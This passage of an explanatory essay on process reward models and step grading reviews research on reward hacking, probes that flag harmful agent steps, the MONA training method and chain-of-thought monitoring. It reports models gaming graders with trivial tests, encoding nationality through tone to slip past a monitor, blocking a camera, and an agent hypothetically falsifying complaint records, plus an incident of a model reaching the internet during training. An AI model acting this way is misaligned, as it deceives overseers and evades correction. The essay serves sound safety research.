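The probe did best each time, but its lead on Gemma was five steps, and calling every Gemma step harmless would have been 83.72% accurate. The comparison also favoured the probe somewhat, because it had trained on labels made under the same rules as the test labels, while the commercial models had only a prompt. From the malicious tasks, the researchers selected steps that clearly carried out an attack and steps in which the agent refused, and left out the ambiguous preparation in between.

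Luo and colleagues also tested whether the probe could raise an alarm one step before a harmful step. It did so for 12 of 13 steps with Llama and 30 of 31 with Qwen. The test included only steps that came just before a harmful one, so a probe that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. They describe this result as preliminary.

The probe learned to predict from activations what a reviewer would conclude from the text, so these results don't show that it detects deception. The researchers labeled steps from the visible commands by matching keywords, having two language models propose labels, and then having people review them. A step counted as harmful if the agent's output directly did something unsafe, such as tampering with passwords. In most of the malicious tasks the user had openly asked for the harm, so neither the agent nor the user was hiding anything.

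The probe's performance also depended on where the harmful aim came from. It no longer flagged the steps reliably when the user's request was innocent and a malicious instruction was in material the agent read during the task. An agent that deceives for its own reasons might differ even more from the training examples.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has found the property it is named after. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,152 components of a Qwen model to recognise whether a prompt contained an instruction, such as to end every answer with a fixed sentence. For that instruction, 650 of the probes were right on all 40 test examples. Yet when the researchers tried to use the best components to make the model end its answers that way, it never did. They suggest that the probes may have picked up superficial differences in wording or format.

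Luo and colleagues have some evidence that their probe found more than that. Adjusting Llama's activations along the probe's direction cut the rate of harmful actions from 73.8% to 16.7%. A random direction also cut it, to 40.0%, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model at all. Reversing the sign of the probe's direction turned all 16 of the refusals they tested into harmful commands.

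To train a probe for deception, a developer needs steps whose honesty is already known. The obvious way to get them is to instruct a model to lie, as OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform. The labels would be reliable, but the probe might learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring and mentions confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour, but the system card gives no results for either. A fair test would use lies that nobody requested and that were exposed by other means, such as checking the shop's stock records and proving that the agent had read them correctly.

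## What happens when a model is trained on step labels

A developer can use a PRM to choose among finished attempts, or use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy model to take highly scored steps more often. Reinforcement learning needs better labels because a PRM that ranks ordinary attempts well may still overrate a few unusual steps, and training makes the policy model take those steps more and more.

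Suppose the online shop's PRM is right about nearly everything but overrates messages in which the agent has checked nothing yet claims to have looked into a problem thoroughly. One attempt in 1,000 contains such a message. If the developer picks the best of eight attempts, fewer than 1% of the groups of eight will contain one (1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008), so the flaw hardly matters. Reinforcement learning, however, repeats the choice over thousands of tasks and adjusts the policy model each time. If each round of training raises the odds of the false claim by half, about half of all attempts will contain it after 17 rounds, and the PRM will misjudge all of those attempts even though it hasn't changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

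### Higher scores without more right answers

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, studied the problem in mathematics, where they could compare a PRM's scores with an answer key. They started from GRPO, a common training method in which the policy model makes several attempts at a problem and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

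and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common on hard problems. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail on all eight of its attempts 66% of the time. Step labels could help here because they distinguish better failures from worse ones.

The crudest way to use step scores is to drop the answer check and reward each attempt with the product of its scores. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, VeriGate uses only the answer check. It uses the process reward model (PRM) only when all attempts fail. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, measured against the average for that problem. The table shows accuracy after training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. AMC is a set of competition problems.

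| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate accounts for most of the recovery, since adding it to the crude method gave results close to VeriGate's. Adding the answer reward to every step score was less effective. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with several weights, and accuracy did not improve consistently.

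The damage also depended on the policy model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the PRM alone scored 61.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 61.7% it scored when trained on the answer check. VeriGate raised the two models' mean accuracy across six tests by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The paper's larger figures, average improvements of about 20% and 12%, are averages of the relative gains on each test.

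When a model was trained on the product of PRM scores, those scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. This is not clear evidence of hacking by itself, because the researchers had selected problems that GRPO kept failing on, and success stayed close to zero with every method, including VeriGate. Scores from a second PRM are stronger evidence. The product-trained model's answers averaged 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models were right less than 2% of the time. The product-trained model had apparently learned to write answers that one particular PRM scores highly. Its wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring stylistic words.

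Even so, a PRM that a policy model can exploit may be better than no signal. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on the hard problems from MATH, it scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with the PRM alone, 20.0% with the answer check, and 35.0% with VeriGate.

VeriGate's comparison with the average also gives some protection, because a stock phrase that raised every score for a problem by the same amount would bring no advantage. A phrase that appeared in only some attempts would still bring one, so the gate is the stronger safeguard. But the gate requires an answer key to determine when to ignore the PRM. The shop has no such key for a well-handled complaint, so the PRM would always control the reward, as it does in the table's two rows without an answer check. Agrawal and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they list tool use and long-horizon planning among the areas that still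 need testing.

### A PRM trained without human labels

Another response is to look for labels that are harder to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without human step labels or an answer key. They gave a general-purpose language model a solution with a minus sign after the step where the first error might be and a plus sign after each earlier step, then measured the probabilities the model assigned to those signs.

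For example, if the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 after three steps, the possibilities score as follows:

- first error at step 1: 0.1
- first error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- first error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054
- no error: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126

The researchers took solutions from PRM800K without their human labels and scored about 13 at a time, so that the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. They trained the PRM to choose error positions that scored well. For comparison, they trained another PRM on the same solutions with the human labels.

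The label-free PRM and the one with human labels were almost equally good at choosing among eight attempts, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0%. The results were very different when Gadetsky and colleagues used the PRMs as rewards in training, where a full run had 532 rounds.

| Policy model | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 rounds | Finished with no sign of hacking |
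| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred rounds | Finished with no sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed after about 30 rounds | Collapsed after about 100 rounds |

With the human-labelled PRM, the policy models ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With the label-free PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop. For example, when asked for the least integer x that satisfies 2|x| + 7 < 17, it wrote that it would start by isolating the absolute value and then only repeated the inequality, and the PRM gave this answer 0.97.

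In the second case, the PRM scored the step correctly. The reward for an attempt was roughly its lowest step score, so further steps could lower the reward but not raise it, and the safest attempt was a single sound step. A perfectly accurate PRM would have the same problem, because the labels cover only the steps the model writes and don't penalize unfinished work. The shop's agent could score just as well by asking for the order number and ending the conversation.

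To find out why the label-free PRM was more robust, Gadetsky and colleagues used it to label PRM800K's solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels by the ordinary supervised method. Policy models trained with this PRM stopped writing empty answers and instead put the whole solution into one long step. This suggests that the form of the hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels rather than on the training procedure, though the researchers have not fully explained the effect. A one-step solution also gets only one label, so the PRM can't grade the parts of the reasoning separately.

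All these experiments used mathematics problems, with three runs for each combination of model and reward. In two of the three cases, the label-free PRM was not hacked during training, so hacking is not inevitable in a run of this length. But its judgements came from a language model that can often assess a line of algebra correctly. On a disputed refund, the same method would use the language model's own opinion as the label. Checking answers only occasionally also seems insufficient. Adding the answer reward on a tenth of the problems did not reliably delay hacking, and hacking began earlier when the human-labelled PRM was used with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

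### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists the reasons DeepSeek gave. It had trouble dividing general reasoning into small, clearly defined steps and telling whether each step was right. Its other reasons were that a reward from a trained model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining that model requires extra work.

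The first two objections concern the labels and would apply even if nobody trained a policy model on them. The third is about training, and its word "inevitably" now looks too strong, because two policy models completed their training with the label-free PRM. But those runs were small, and DeepSeek was concerned about large-scale training.

For R1-Zero, the first version of the model, DeepSeek used only rules that checked the answer and its format. According to an updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of R1's training added rewards from trained models for helpfulness and safety, where no simple rule can decide what is good. Hacking appeared there too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when the helpfulness reward model has systematic biases, the policy model can learn to write responses that score well but that people don't prefer, and its performance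 on complex reasoning can suffer. These rewards graded whole responses rather than steps, but they show that DeepSeek could avoid learned rewards only where rules could check the response.

### The safety argument for grading steps

Despite these problems, some researchers consider step grading the safer way to train. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, made this case in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues endorsed it. If a developer rewards only outcomes, training strengthens every method that produces a good-looking outcome, including methods nobody anticipated. To prevent a bad method, the developer has to notice it, understand it and change the reward. This becomes harder as agents grow more capable. An agent may also influence the outcome measure itself, for example by suppressing an error message.

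If the developer instead rewards a step only when a grader understands why it is a good idea, a method that no grader can make sense of earns no reward, even if nobody recognises it as harmful. This is an advantage because the developer no longer has to find every bad plan. Graders only have to withhold approval from steps whose merits they can't see, and they don't need to be as capable as the agent to do that.

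This argument has a gap, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards for later steps as well as its own. VeriGate does the same whenever its PRM is in use. An agent can therefore gain by taking a step that the grader scores slightly low if that step makes a much larger reward possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that this kind of training favours a process that both looks good and earns a high reward at the end, so undetected bad strategies can still survive.

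### How MONA changes the credit for a step

MONA, which the researchers developed at Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i learns to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

for the step it is taking. Approval is the grader's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The grader makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. An agent trained this way can still work towards distant goals. It learns to ask for an order number, for example, because the grader expects the number to be useful later.

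Suppose the shop rewards its agent partly through customer surveys. The agent can close an angry customer's complaint as "resolved by phone", although nobody phoned her. If it does, the grader deducts 0.1 because the entry looks slightly odd. Nobody notices that the entry also removes her from the survey list, and without her bad review, a later reward is 1.0 higher.

| | Leaves the complaint open | Closes it as "resolved by phone" |
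|---|---|---|
| Approval for the step | 0 | −0.1 |
| Later reward from the survey | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total under ordinary training | 0 | +0.9 |
| Total under MONA | 0 | −0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the false entry, and discounting does little to prevent this. With γ = 0.95, the entry would still increase the discounted return if the survey reward came 44 steps later (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.105). Under MONA, the later reward never counts towards the step that prepared it. Mild disapproval is then enough to discourage the entry, even if the grader doesn't see how it leads to the later reward.

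Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive extends only to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers built three environments in which an agent could earn more reward by following a bad plan of at least two steps. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with the same rewards for each step under ordinary training and MONA. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how each method assigned credit.

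In the programming environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then a program. A grader model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem, and the program earned more reward the more of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, some of which shared the same expected output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

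The loan environment had a rule against using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. For one Welsh applicant, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low, while for an English applicant with identical finances, it stressed how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy fell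 sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

One experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers had reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so it rarely tried doing so openly.

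The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so a second box was worth up to 100 extra moves. When training took enough future steps into account, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, but it did not learn this with MONA. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed credit from a few more future steps to do the job well. Even with large errors, they could still find a setting that worked without hacking.

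These are small, purpose-built tests, and two of them have only two steps. In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in auctions and could earn more by colluding. Ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the test could not show whether MONA prevents it. Multi-step reward hacking is evidently possible, but training may not find it even when it would bring more reward.

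### Approval that depends on outcomes

The approval in MONA must come from a forecast. In another version of the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each rewrite and used its result as the approval. The hacking came back because the fixed copy could detect nationality from the tone of the rewritten text. So rollout labels are unsuitable as approval in MONA, even though they give one score per step.

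The MONA paper ranks several ways of producing approval by how safe they are. The safest is for graders to ask whether the step would help them complete the task by their own plan, but this is also the most restrictive, since graders must know how to do the whole job. A less strict option, which the researchers expect to suit most cases, is to ask how useful the step seems if the agent carries on. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is less safe. The least safe option is to base it on observed real outcomes, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

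This advice conflicts with *RLHS*, in which evaluators see simulated consequences before they grade. The two methods guard against different errors. Simulating a customer's use of a leaky coat exposes an agent's false praise for it. But if the agent removes unhappy customers from a survey, a grader who sees the later results may reward the step that spoiled them. Farquhar and colleagues would still have graders forecast consequences, and would deal with misleading single steps by other means, such as giving graders better help. That seems reasonable where an agent can influence how the outcome is measured. Hindsight may be more useful in a shop that reliably learns which coats leak.

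### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA does not learn a good strategy if the grader can't see why it is good. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. MONA would probably have discouraged it. This would have no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning perfectly, but in customer service a baffling step that raises the satisfaction score might be either brilliant or a trick, and MONA gives up the brilliant steps to avoid the tricks.

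The loss in performance depends on the quality of the approval. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the grader has perfect foresight. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, measured by the environment's own reward. But good forecasts cost money. The researchers suggest that a developer could use prediction markets or even whole research projects to judge steps during training. A developer can also give each step credit for rewards from the next few steps, which usually improves performance but leaves more room for hacking.

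MONA does not correct a single bad step that the grader approves. If a grader who thinks only of the buyer gives the agent +0.5 for cancelling the hold on the shop's last coat, the total under MONA is still +0.5, and training makes the agent cancel such holds more often. MONA removes only the credit a step gets from later steps, and here the mistake is in the credit for the step itself. The agent also still has an incentive to win approval by making a step look better than it is. MONA doesn't prevent the agent from flattering a customer who is wrong either, because that takes only one reply.

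The size of a step therefore matters, because an agent that can close the complaint, edit the survey list and report success in one script does all of that in a single step. The researchers recommend making steps no larger than the grader can evaluate accurately. They argue that bad single steps are usually easier to detect than bad plans, which is plausible for an unauthorised refund but less so for values on which graders disagree. MONA also removes only an incentive, so an agent could still carry out a bad plan by chance or because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in training.

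In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They recommended improving monitoring first. Agents have since become more capable. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, so the incident doesn't refute the advice. But reaching the internet is easier to notice than an agent gradually removing unhappy customers from a survey list.

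### Whether to grade private reasoning

A developer who grades an agent's steps must also decide whether to grade the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. In PRM800K, the written reasoning is the work being graded, whereas an agent's private reasoning is preparation for its work. Grading that reasoning could stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out and discourage the agent from doing the right thing for a bad reason. The main concern is that a model trained on such grades may learn to write reasoning that satisfies the grader instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing.

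The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They still allow graders to penalise a model's actions, and recommend doing so when a model tries to exploit its test environment.

OpenAI still reads the reasoning to monitor the model for problems. According to Business Today, probes first check a model's internal activity for patterns, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate the full transcript. If they find a problem, they alert a person. An alert doesn't change the reward, so in principle it puts no pressure on what the model writes. But if the developer discards the flagged attempts and trains on the rest, monitoring does affect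 training, because the policy model then learns only from reasoning that the monitor passed.

Keeping the two apart is also hard in practice. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had been able to read the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) OpenAI offered evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. This is reassuring about limited, accidental exposure, but it is weaker evidence about a PRM that deliberately grades every line of reasoning, because that would put much more training pressure on that reasoning. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now measures how reliably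 monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions during training, as well as before deployment.

A developer can follow this practice and still use step labels. For a mathematics problem, the model can reason privately and then write out a solution for the grader to mark line by line. For the shop's agent, the grader can label messages, database queries and refunds, but it then has less evidence of why the agent took each step. It can still mark a claim that contradicts the stock database as wrong, but the reward can't depend on whether the agent's reasoning showed a mistake or a plan to sell a more expensive coat.
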